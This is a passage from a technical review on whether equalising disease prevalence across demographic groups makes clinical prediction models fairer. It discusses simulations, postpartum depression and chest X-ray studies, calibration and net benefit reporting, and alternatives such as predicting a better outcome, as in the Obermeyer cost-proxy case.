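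The test set contained only 100 images, so each AUROC could be off by more than 0.1, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.73. The correction may not always be the right size. With MedImageInsight, a ready-made medical image encoder, recalibration raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.89 on images that contradicted the pattern and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 on the others. The model then did better on the contradicting images, which suggests that the correction went too far.

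The method also requires knowing each image's group when the model is used. A separate program could detect drains, but any image it misclassified would get the wrong correction. Kina and Petersen also had to use a drain detector to label their CheXpert images, and they kept only the images it classified most confidently.

They suggest that a shared prevalence may also be a better aim for fairness between people, and point out that it removes the conflict between calibration and equal average scores. The predictions are then calibrated to an imagined population in which the groups have the same prevalence. For chest drains, that population is close to the relevant one, undiagnosed patients. For dementia, a shared prevalence would repeat the errors of the memory-test model that ignored age.

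Kina and Petersen observe that the choice of shared prevalence doesn't matter for their condition, since groups calibrated to one shared value can be recalibrated together to any other. Any shared prevalence is enough for ranking patients, but the risk a doctor gives a patient will be accurate only if it is based on the correct prevalence for that patient's group.

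## Which group gains and which loses when rates are equalised

Balancing lowers the predicted risks of the higher-prevalence group and raises those of the lower-prevalence group. At a fixed threshold, the model therefore misses more cases in the first group and fewer in the second. The size of this effect can't be measured cleanly in real datasets because nobody knows how many of their labels are wrong, so Ionescu and colleagues simulated people whose true outcomes they knew.

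### A simulation with accurate labels

Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people, described by their group and three characteristics unrelated to group. Prevalence was 10% in group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the people, which gave six conditions. The researchers repeated the simulation 3,000 times. Each time, they trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of the data, with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights, and tested them on the rest. They classified a person as positive if the predicted risk was 50% or more.

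The table shows what the weights changed for logistic regression when group A was the minority. (The missed cases in the second and third rows follow from the published rates.)

| Group | Prevalence | Share flagged | False negative rate | Missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority with higher prevalence | 13.5% | −1.5 points | +6.1 points | +82 |
| Majority in the same datasets | 10% | +0.4 points | −2.1 points | −21 |
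| Minority with lower prevalence | 7% | +1.7 points | −11.2 points | −78 |
| Majority in the same datasets | 10% | −0.4 points | +2.0 points | +20 |

When the minority had the higher prevalence, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The difference between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases, which a developer who looked only at the difference would not see. When the minority had the lower prevalence, the difference shrank from 15.8 points to 2.6, and 85% of the reduction came from finding more of the minority's cases.

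The weights hardly changed the total number of missed cases. Among 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in the higher-prevalence minority, they added about 16 missed cases in the minority and removed about 17 in the majority. Because the minority was a quarter the size of the majority, its increase per person was about four times the majority's decrease.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition, too little to serve as a warning. In the higher-prevalence minority, the weighted model stopped flagging people whose true risk was just above the threshold, between 50% and about 56%. Per 10,000 members, it flagged 154 fewer people, of whom 82 were cases and 72 were not. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so the 82 additional missed cases were nearly offset by the 72 avoided false alarms.

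Few hospitals would give a missed case and a false alarm equal weight. At a threshold of 20%, the same shift would affect people with true risks between 20% and 24%, and there would be three or four fewer false alarms among healthy people for each extra missed case. The study used only the 50% threshold, so a developer can't apply the figure of 82 at other thresholds.

### Why the smaller group moves most

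Kamiran and Calders' weights move every group to the overall prevalence, which is always closest to the largest group's. If prevalence is 13.5% in the minority and 10% in the majority, the overall prevalence is 10.7%. By the odds formula, the weights then multiply the minority's predicted odds by 0.77 and the majority's by only 1.08. When the groups were equally large, the false negative rate of the higher-prevalence group rose by 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, which is between the rises seen when that group was the minority and when it was the majority.

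The harm to the minority therefore comes partly from the chosen target. If the developer aimed for 13.5% in both groups, the minority's predictions would stay the same and the majority's would rise. The model would miss no additional cases, but it would raise more false alarms in the majority. The extra false alarms might be acceptable if a positive result leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to surgery.

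The pattern held for all six classifiers. The higher-prevalence minority's false negative rate rose by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients). The decision tree's false negative rates for this minority and the majority differed by only 0.3 points before balancing, but afterwards the minority's was 4.3 points higher.

A likely explanation is that group membership itself raised people's risk in the simulation, so more of the minority's cases had otherwise healthy-looking characteristics. A model that ignored group membership would miss more of these cases. The original tree had apparently relied on group membership just enough to prevent this, and balancing weakened that reliance. Routinely balancing the data would therefore have created a disparity that the original tree did not have.

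The simulation was much simpler than real data. Only the group column identified a person's group. Hospitals often leave race out of a model, but it can still be partly inferred from other features, and Ionescu and colleagues expect the effects to be less predictable in that case. The prediction task was also unusually easy, with an AUROC of 0.96 for logistic regression.

### The link to demographic parity

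*Demographic parity* means that a model flags the same share of every group. Developers often reweight training data for a different reason, to make error rates more equal. But the reweighting gives every group the same share of cases, so the model learns to flag more similar shares of each group.

When true prevalence differs between groups, flagging the same share of each group guarantees errors. In the running example, flagging 12% of each group means flagging 960 people in group A, which has 800 cases, and 240 in group B, which has 400. Even a model that ranked everyone perfectly would raise 160 false alarms in group A and miss 160 cases in group B.

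Reweighting only partly achieves demographic parity. In the simulation, it cut the difference in flagged shares from 4.1 points to 2.1 when the minority had the higher prevalence. A person in that minority had twice the odds of the outcome as an otherwise identical person in the majority. But the minority's overall odds were only 1.4 times as high, because other characteristics made many people's outcomes nearly certain whichever group they were in. The weights removed only this factor of 1.4, so in the reweighted data a person in the minority still had about 1.4 times the odds of an otherwise identical person in the majority.

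Ionescu and colleagues conclude that reweighting may be suitable when the groups should receive positive predictions equally often and there is evidence that bias produces too many for one group and too few for the other.

### Postpartum depression under different labels

Studies of postpartum depression show that who gains from equalising rates depends heavily on the label. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) used Medicaid records, starting from 573,634 women. White women's adjusted odds of recorded postpartum depression were about twice those of Black women. Without correction, a logistic regression model flagged Black women 31% as often as White women, and the share of recorded cases it identified was 19 percentage points lower among Black women. After reweighting, the model flagged Black women 79% as often and identified nearly the same share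 of recorded cases in both groups.

These labels don't reliably show who was depressed, because they include only depression that a clinician recognised. Among mothers with symptoms in the Michigan survey described earlier, clinicians had diagnosed a much smaller share of the Black mothers. Reweighting therefore probably moved the predictions in the right direction, but the nearly equal detection rates apply only to recognised cases.

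Wong and colleagues used data from a Los Angeles hospital that routinely screens patients after a live birth, so their label depended much less on who received screening. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities had about 1.4 times the odds of a positive screen. Reweighting these data had the opposite effect.

| Minority patients compared with non-Hispanic White patients | Without weights | With weights |
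|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 23.8 points higher | 2.2 points higher |
| False negative rate | 18.4 points lower | 1.8 points higher |

The weights gave more importance to White patients' positive screens, which were relatively rare. Wong and colleagues warn that the more equal figures may hide a new bias against minority patients. The AUROC also fell by 0.004 to 0.026 in all six combinations of model and questionnaire.

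Wong and colleagues' label, a questionnaire score, is better than a diagnosis code but still isn't a diagnosis. They cite research in which low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. If the same happened in their data, the true gap was larger than the recorded one, and equalising prevalence moved the predictions even further from the truth.

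In the hospital data that Liu and colleagues studied, depression was recorded less than half as often in non-White patients as in White patients in 2019. At a threshold of 30%, the original model flagged 95% of recorded cases. A version retrained without race flagged 94%, but three reweighted versions flagged only 66% to 72%.

The reweighted versions gained little in return, since they flagged non-White patients about half as often as White patients, as did the version that left out race. The reweighted versions still ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.96 or 0.97, so a lower threshold might have recovered many of the missed cases. Liu and colleagues chose the version without race. They acknowledge that equalising error rates assumes accurate labels, and that their labels, which came from diagnosis codes and doctors' notes, may have missed some patients who need care.

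### Weak models enlarge the differences

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used four models to predict who would drop out of treatment for opioid addiction. The data covered 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment in the US. Dropout was recorded in 60% of Black patients' courses and 53% of White patients', but the models' false positive rates were 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients.

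The prevalence gap was no larger than in the simulation. One group had 1.3 to 1.5 times the other's odds of the outcome in the simulation, in Wong and colleagues' data and in these treatment records. But the simulated models ranked people almost perfectly, while those trained on real data had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.69. A weak model distinguishes poorly between people in the same group, so most of its predictions are close to that group's average. If the threshold is also near that average, a small difference between the groups' averages puts many more people from one group above it.

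Reweighting reduced the difference in false positive rates between Black and White patients to between 1.4 and 4.5 percentage points. Whether this helped Black patients depends on what a clinic does when the model flags someone. If the clinic monitors flagged patients, fewer Black patients would be monitored unnecessarily. But the original models had also identified a larger share of dropouts among Black patients than among White patients, by 22 to 25 points, and reweighting nearly closed that difference too. If the clinic offers flagged patients transport or counselling, some Black patients who needed help may no longer receive it.

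Wang and colleagues found that all three correction methods they tried, including reweighting, often raised the error rate of at least one group. Reweighting by age widened the difference in false positive rates for two of the four models, from 5.3 to 7.5 points and from 4.4 to 7.4.

The labels are the clinics' recorded reasons for discharge. A patient who stops attending counts as a dropout, but one expelled for breaking the clinic's rules does not. If clinics expel one group more readily, the recorded dropout rates will misrepresent who needs support.

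### Pneumonia in men and women

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tested balancing on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. Their original model detected pneumonia better in men, with an AUROC of 0.882 compared with 0.837 in women. They then made the four combinations of sex and diagnosis equally common in every batch of training images. Balancing alone reduced the difference in AUROC from 0.045 to 0.027. Training the model to keep the patient's sex out of its internal features reduced it to 0.003, and using both methods reduced it to 0.026.

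The test set had only 1,000 images, and each of these differences could be off by about 0.045, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The sampling also changed the share of women, the overall share of pneumonia cases and any prevalence gap at once, so the improvement, if real, may have come from any of them.

Haupt and colleagues report how many errors the combined method made on a test set that included, for each sex, 250 people with pneumonia and 250 without it.

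| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

Among women, the model found one more case and raised four fewer false alarms. The difference between men and women in cases found still grew, from 5 to 14, because men gained more. In the simulation, by contrast, the difference shrank while one group lost. A developer therefore needs the error rates for each group, not just the difference between them, to see whether each group gained or lost.

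These are probably the most reliable real labels described here, because experts checked the images. They aren't perfect, since people who read X-rays often disagree about pneumonia. The images also come from the NIH collection in which chest drains caused errors in earlier models.

### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether making a model fairer must make it less accurate. If the labels are correct and a model already makes the best possible decisions, changing those decisions to equalise rates can't improve accuracy and usually reduces it. But many models are far from making the best possible decisions, so a correction can sometimes make them both fairer and more accurate.

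Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, tested a new training method on four large medical image datasets. They measured fairness by comparing, between groups, the chance that a model ranks a case from the group above a non-case from the whole dataset. The difference between groups shrank in 15 of 17 comparisons, usually by more than a third. The AUROC mostly changed by less than 1%, though it rose by up to 2.3% for glaucoma. Oversampling improved fairness only sometimes, and by less than the new method did.

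AUROC fell most, by about 2.5%, with a COVID-19 collection in which 70% of images from Black patients and 37% of those from White patients were positive. A difference that large probably reflects which patients were included in the collection. If so, part of the loss came from removing a correlation between race and diagnosis that wouldn't have helped in a clinic.

*FairSelect* (2026) compared corrections at several stages of building a model. Only a minority of the runs that used a single method improved fairness, and many had no effect or widened the differences between groups. Some combinations of methods improved both fairness and performance. The largest improvements came where the original model had treated the groups very differently.

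The average loss can be small even when one group's loss is serious. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *levelling down* for making a better-served group worse off when this helps no one else. They argue that it is rarely justifiable, especially in medicine, where finding a person's cancer is valuable whatever happens to other people. They would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) similarly adds the condition that a fairness method must not harm any group, and warns of a "race to the bottom" without it.

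By this definition, much of the extra harm to the higher-prevalence minority in the simulation was levelling down. The majority's gain didn't require it, as the alternative target of 13.5% shows. This argument is weaker when a clinic has a fixed number of appointments, because finding more cases in one group then means offering fewer appointments to the other.

### When lower measured accuracy is acceptable

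All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Ionescu and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy need not be a problem if those outcomes reflect discrimination. If a bank wrongly rejected qualified Black applicants in the past, a model that approves such applicants will be marked wrong for correct predictions. The same happens when a model correctly predicts disease in patients whose diagnosis was missed.

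Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have depression, but doctors have recorded only 50 of these cases. Three models each flag 40 of the recorded cases. The first flags nobody else. The second also flags 35 women with unrecorded depression, and the third also flags 35 healthy women.

| Additional women flagged | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| 35 with unrecorded depression | 95.5% | 97.5% |
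| 35 without depression | 95.5% | 90.5% |

The model with the highest measured accuracy misses 60 women. Finding 35 of them lowers measured accuracy by 3.5 points but raises true accuracy by the same amount.

One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any loss. A developer whose balanced model performs badly can always blame the labels, and the records can't prove the developer wrong. For example, the predictions of the models in the last two rows differ from the records equally often, although one model is much better than the first model and the other is much worse.

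Checking this requires a label without the suspected fault. A clinician could interview a random sample of the additional women without knowing why the model had flagged them. If most have depression, the fall in measured accuracy was acceptable, but if few do, the balanced model is worse. As with relabelling, the sample should also include women no model flagged.

An independent label can also be flawed, as the questionnaires in Los Angeles may have been. There may be no good independent label for re-arrest. Without one, a developer can still argue that the records are biased, but can't use a loss of accuracy as evidence that balancing has corrected them.

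## Testing a balanced model

A developer who has balanced the training data needs two test sets. The first should match the deployment population, including the true prevalence in each group, because prevalence affects both calibration and the proportion of flagged patients who are ill. In the second, every group should have the same prevalence and the same mix of ages. If one group still has more errors in the second set, differences in prevalence or age among the tested patients can't be the cause. The model may still have learned to score the groups differently because of a prevalence gap in the training data.

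### Why the true prevalence matters

Doctors usually describe a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of cases it finds (100% minus the false negative rate), and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged (100% minus the false positive rate). Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in every group. These are the results for 1,000 people:

| Prevalence | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Precision |
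|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |

If the disease affects 20% of one group and 5% of another, two-thirds of the flagged patients in the first group are ill, but fewer than a third in the second. A test set with equal numbers of cases and non-cases in each group would give a precision of 89% for both, leading the clinic to expect far fewer false alarms than it would get.

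### When sensitivity and specificity carry over

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable when prevalence changes. This is safe if prevalence changes only through random resampling of cases and non-cases. A model that detects 80% of group B's cases will detect about 80% of any random sample of them, however many healthy people the developer adds. Equalising prevalence in the test set therefore can't by itself close a gap between groups in error rates at a fixed threshold or in within-group AUROC. Either gap can close only if the kinds of cases or non-cases in the test set also change.

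Matching on age makes such a change. In the earlier example, the disease affects 5% of people under 60 and 30% of older people, and group B is older. If the model wrongly flags 10% of healthy people under 60 and 30% of healthy older people in both groups, the false positive rate is 13.1% in group A and 20.5% in group B. The rates would be equal if the healthy people in each group had the same mix of ages.

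A developer can get the same answer by weighting, without discarding anyone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) recommends weighting the whole population to match one group's mix of patients, then comparing its results with that group's. Here, healthy people weighted to match group B's ages would have a false positive rate of 20.5%, the same as group B's, so age explains the whole difference.

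A gap can be unfair even when it can be explained. The model may do badly on older people only because it trained on too few of them, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that a weighted comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a task that is harder in some patients. The choice of what to match on also needs a reason. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) looks for risk factors that could explain a gap, but still counts the gap as unfair if the factor is linked to the group through selection bias or has nothing to do with lung cancer.

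Sensitivity and specificity are less dependable in a new population because its patients may have milder disease or other illnesses. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. It also quantifies the pattern that Habibzadeh described, reporting that specificity falls by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. At that rate, a specificity of 90% measured at 20% prevalence would become 91.5% to 97.5% at 5% prevalence. Precision would then be 33% to 63%, rather than the 30% in the table.

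We should expect two groups to have equal error rates only under narrow conditions. Pfohl and colleagues show that a difference in prevalence can fully explain a difference in performance if the disease produces the same signs in both groups and the model doesn't use group membership. In the running example, a model that uses group membership estimates the risk for patients with the shadow at 31% in group A and 50% in group B. At a threshold of 40%, it finds 60% of group B's cases and none of group A's, and resampling the test set to equal prevalence would not change either figure. Even the best possible model will usually have unequal error rates, so a gap that remains after matching is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the model is faulty.

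Selection bias can distort the results of both tests. If all of group B's recorded cases are severe, a model that flags everyone with the shadow appears to find 90% of the group's cases. At a clinic that also sees mild cases, it would find 60%.

### Chest X-rays and brain scans

Glocker and colleagues tested chest X-ray models on the original test images, then on sets resampled so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and equal disease prevalence. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

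| Error rate | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positives, CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", false positives, MIMIC | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, false negatives, CheXpert | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| | Resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion, false negatives, MIMIC | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
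| | Resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Resampling removed most of the gap for "no finding" but hardly changed the higher miss rate for pleural effusion in Black patients. Equal prevalence alone can't produce the reduction in the "no finding" gap, which probably came from matching ages (Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average), a different mix of diseases among the ill patients, or a different threshold.

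Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other collection and found much the same gaps. They took this as a hint that the test images caused the gaps. For pleural effusion, this evidence is weak, because the recorded prevalence was lower among Black patients in both collections, so a model trained on either could have learned to give them lower scores.

The confidence intervals in the resampled tests are too narrow. On CheXpert, the model's sensitivity for "no finding" in Black patients was 84% (95% interval 80% to 88%). After resampling it was 81% (80% to 82%), although the test set contained no new patients. Resampling had copied scans, and the calculation apparently counted the copies as independent scans. A developer can avoid this by drawing a random sample of the original patients, rebalancing it, and repeating the procedure many times.

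In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) balanced a test set by age and race together, with the same disease prevalence in every combination. The gap between racial groups shrank for "no finding", and the gap between age groups shrank for enlarged hearts. Other gaps remained large, so the mix of patients in the test set was only part of the cause.

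Newer studies have also found gaps that remain after rebalancing. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a large pretrained X-ray model, to detect eight findings in MIMIC. On a rebalanced test set, the most accurate version narrowed some gaps in AUROC and widened others.

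Their study used only AUROC, which may not reveal differences in error rates at a shared threshold. On the original MIMIC test set, Glocker and colleagues' model had a higher AUROC for pleural effusion in Black patients (0.91) than in White patients (0.89), yet it missed a larger share of Black patients' cases. It ranked Black patients well but gave them scores that were too low for the threshold used for both groups.

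The strictest recent test is *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026), which used brain scans from 142 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 142 without it in each of three groups: White, African American and Hispanic. The researchers matched the groups on age and sex, then trained and tested models on separate parts of this balanced set. The false negative rate was still 16.2 percentage points higher for African American participants and 13.0 points higher for Hispanic participants than for White participants.

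Ho and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but these come from repeatedly splitting the same 852 people. By a rough calculation from the number of cases, each gap has an uncertainty of up to 12 points either way, so both gaps are probably real but imprecisely measured. A model trained on one group was also most accurate on that group, which suggests that the scans differ between groups in ways that equalising prevalence can't correct.

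### What to report for each group

A developer should report these results for every group, before and after balancing, on the test set with the true prevalence:

- the number of cases and the prevalence
- AUROC
- the calibration intercept and slope
- the false negative and false positive rates at the threshold the clinic will use
- net benefit at that threshold

The calibration intercept and slope come from a small regression on the test data:

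log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds predicted by the model

The developer fixes the slope at 1 to find the intercept, then refits the regression with the slope free to vary. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. In the validation of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues found an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. The spread of the predictions was about right, but the predicted odds needed multiplying by about 2.2.

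*Net benefit* measures whether acting on a model does more good than harm:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people tested and t is the threshold. At the 10% threshold for ADNEX, t ÷ (1 − t) is 1/9, so each false alarm offsets one-ninth of a correctly flagged case. Among 894 women, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44. Treating every tumour as malignant would have scored 0.43 and treating none as malignant would have scored zero, so ADNEX was slightly better than treating every tumour as malignant.

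Net benefit can't exceed prevalence, so a group with less disease will usually have a lower net benefit even if the model performs well for it. The useful comparison is between the same group's net benefit before and after balancing.

The next table applies the list to the running example, assuming that the disease really affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B and that the clinic treats at a threshold of 40%.

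| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False negative rate | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Net benefit | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Balancing reduces the difference in false negative rates from 60 points to zero, but only because the model now misses every case in group B. A developer who reported only the difference, or only AUROC, would see no problem. The example is extreme because the shadow is the only sign, but the same thing happened to a lesser degree in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation.

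### How many cases a group needs

Small groups make all these results uncertain. If a model finds 28 of 40 cases, its sensitivity is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40), or 7.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 323 cases, which at 5% prevalence means testing nearly 6,500 people from that group.

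Published intervals for a single demographic group can be wide. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* tests a model that distinguishes two types of heart failure and reports a sensitivity of 76% in Black patients, with an interval of 60% to 91%.

Testing both models on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose the original model finds 28 of the 40 cases and the balanced model finds 25 of those 28 and no others. Sensitivity falls by 7.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. If the two models had been tested on different sets of 40 cases, the uncertainty would be about 21 points either way.

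Estimating the calibration slope takes even more data. In a worked example for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives a minimum of 149 cases for a reasonably precise AUROC and 408 for the slope. Those figures are for a whole validation study, so a developer who wants equally precise results for each group needs about that many cases in each. Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many validation studies are too small even without dividing the patients into groups.

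Unlabelled records can make up part of the shortfall. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) compared the error rates of a heart-enlargement model in men and women, using 500 X-rays that radiologists had labelled and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Adding the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated gaps by 56% to 61%, which narrows their confidence intervals by about a third.

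### Recognising a failed correction

A shifted intercept is the easiest failure to detect. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) balanced their training data by outcome, regardless of group. About 9% of the original records had the outcome, so equalising the numbers of cases and non-cases should produce an intercept of about −2.3. The observed intercepts were −2.32 for logistic regression and −2.26 for boosted trees, although the AUROCs were respectable, at 0.80 and 0.82.

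Rescaling everyone's predictions together mostly fixed overall calibration but widened the calibration differences between groups. A developer who has equalised prevalence across groups should look for intercepts that shift in opposite directions, like the −0.20 and 0.61 in the table.

If a gap closed only because the model got worse for one group, as in the table, that group will have a higher error rate or a lower net benefit than before balancing.

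A gap can also return when a model is used at another hospital. Yang and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert whose false positive rates for "no finding" differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. On MIMIC, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. They also compared many models trained on MIMIC. For five of the 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC tended to have larger gaps on images from elsewhere.

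Yang and colleagues found that choosing the models whose features encoded the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing those with the smallest gap at the original site. Gupta and colleagues' results make this doubtful as a general rule, because the version of their model that encoded race most weakly had some of the largest gaps. Their tests covered far fewer models and used only MIMIC, so they don't refute the finding about new sites, but a developer still needs to measure the gap at each hospital.

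The hardest problem to notice is label bias that the test set shares with the training data. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling can't correct wrong labels and can make the groups less comparable. Suppose 10% of group B are ill but doctors have recorded only half of the cases. If a developer resamples the group to a recorded prevalence of 10%, about 5% of the recorded non-cases are actually ill, so the true prevalence in the test set is 14.7%. In a group with accurate records, the same resampling would give a true prevalence of 10%.

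Expert relabelling, described earlier, can reveal this too. If many of group B's apparent false positives turn out to be ill but few of group A's do, the test labels are biased, and the measured error rates can't show whether balancing helped.

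## Remedies other than equal prevalence

If relabelling shows that the recorded outcome is wrong more often in one group than in another, reweighting the data will rarely fix the problem, and the developer needs to predict a different outcome. Other causes of unequal results need other remedies, several of which require the model to use group membership explicitly.

### Predict a better outcome

The best-known case of a badly chosen outcome is a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Without using race, the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how ill they would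 be. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores.

The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But cost was a poor measure of illness, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias in Black patients' dealings with doctors. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

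Equalising the rate of high costs would probably have made this worse. Black patients made up 12% of the records but 18% of those above the cut-off, and their average cost was higher than White patients' ($8,442 against $7,540). Balancing would therefore have lowered their scores, which were already too low for how ill they were. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose to 46.5%.

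They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients' share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
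| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Switching to an outcome that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%.

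A better outcome to predict is hard to find. A count of chronic illnesses leaves out any that were never diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues could partly check the count against blood tests and blood pressure readings, which many developers don't have. Those measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a way to compare possible outcomes using a small sample. The method, AEquity, trains a network to compress and reconstruct each group's records, measures how its error falls as the number of records grows, and uses that curve to estimate how many records the group requires. If the estimates differ greatly between groups with the same label, the label may apply to different kinds of people in each group. In a test on the health-cost problem with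 1,024 patients, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the outcome was total cost, but did not clearly differ when the outcome was chronic illnesses.

AEquity would have pointed to the better outcome here, but it measures whether labelled groups are similar, not whether the labels are correct. It could show a large difference even with perfect labels if a disease really looks different in men and women, and it could show no difference if the labels are equally bad in both groups. A developer can use it to decide which outcomes to investigate, but still needs outside evidence to choose between them.

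### Keep a real difference and use what explains it

If the prevalence gap is real, the developer should keep the natural rates and give the model the information that explains the gap. A direct measure of the risk factor is best, as with cystatin C in the kidney equations. If nobody has measured the risk factor, group membership may be the best available substitute.

Group membership can improve predictions even when prevalence is the same in every group. Suppose a quarter of the people in both groups have a relative with a disease, and the disease affects 16% of those people and 4% of everyone else. Prevalence is then 7% in both groups. Everyone in group A knows their family history, but half of the people in group B with an affected relative don't know they have one and answer "no" when asked.

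| Answer about relatives | True risk in A | True risk in B | Prediction without group, equal-sized groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| No | 4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |

Without the group as an input, the model understates the risk of everyone in group B who answers "no". Balancing prevalence would change nothing, because it is already equal across the groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes this kind of problem in a real cohort, where Black participants' family histories were less completely reported and a model without race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the cohort with the highest predicted risk under that model, and 74.4% when the model included race.

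However, group membership is a crude substitute for how well someone knows their family history. Someone in group B who knows theirs well would also receive the 5.7% prediction, even though their risk is 4%. Recording family history more carefully would help both people who know their history well and people who don't.

In a simple model such as logistic regression, adding the group as an input raises or lowers the predicted risk of everyone in that group, but each sign of disease still has the same weight in every group. If a sign is more informative in women than in men, the developer can fit separate models, but each model then learns from fewer cases. In the running example, group B's model would have 400 instead of 1,200. A separate model isn't always better even for the group it serves, as Čevora and colleagues found with women's kidney scans. As a compromise, the developer can fit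 one model and let the weights differ between groups only for the few signs known to predict disease differently.

### Recalibrate within subgroups

A model can have the right inputs and still give predictions that are too high or too low for some people. Correcting each group separately may not be enough, because everyone belongs to several groups. A model could be calibrated for women and for Black patients but still understate the risk of Black women.

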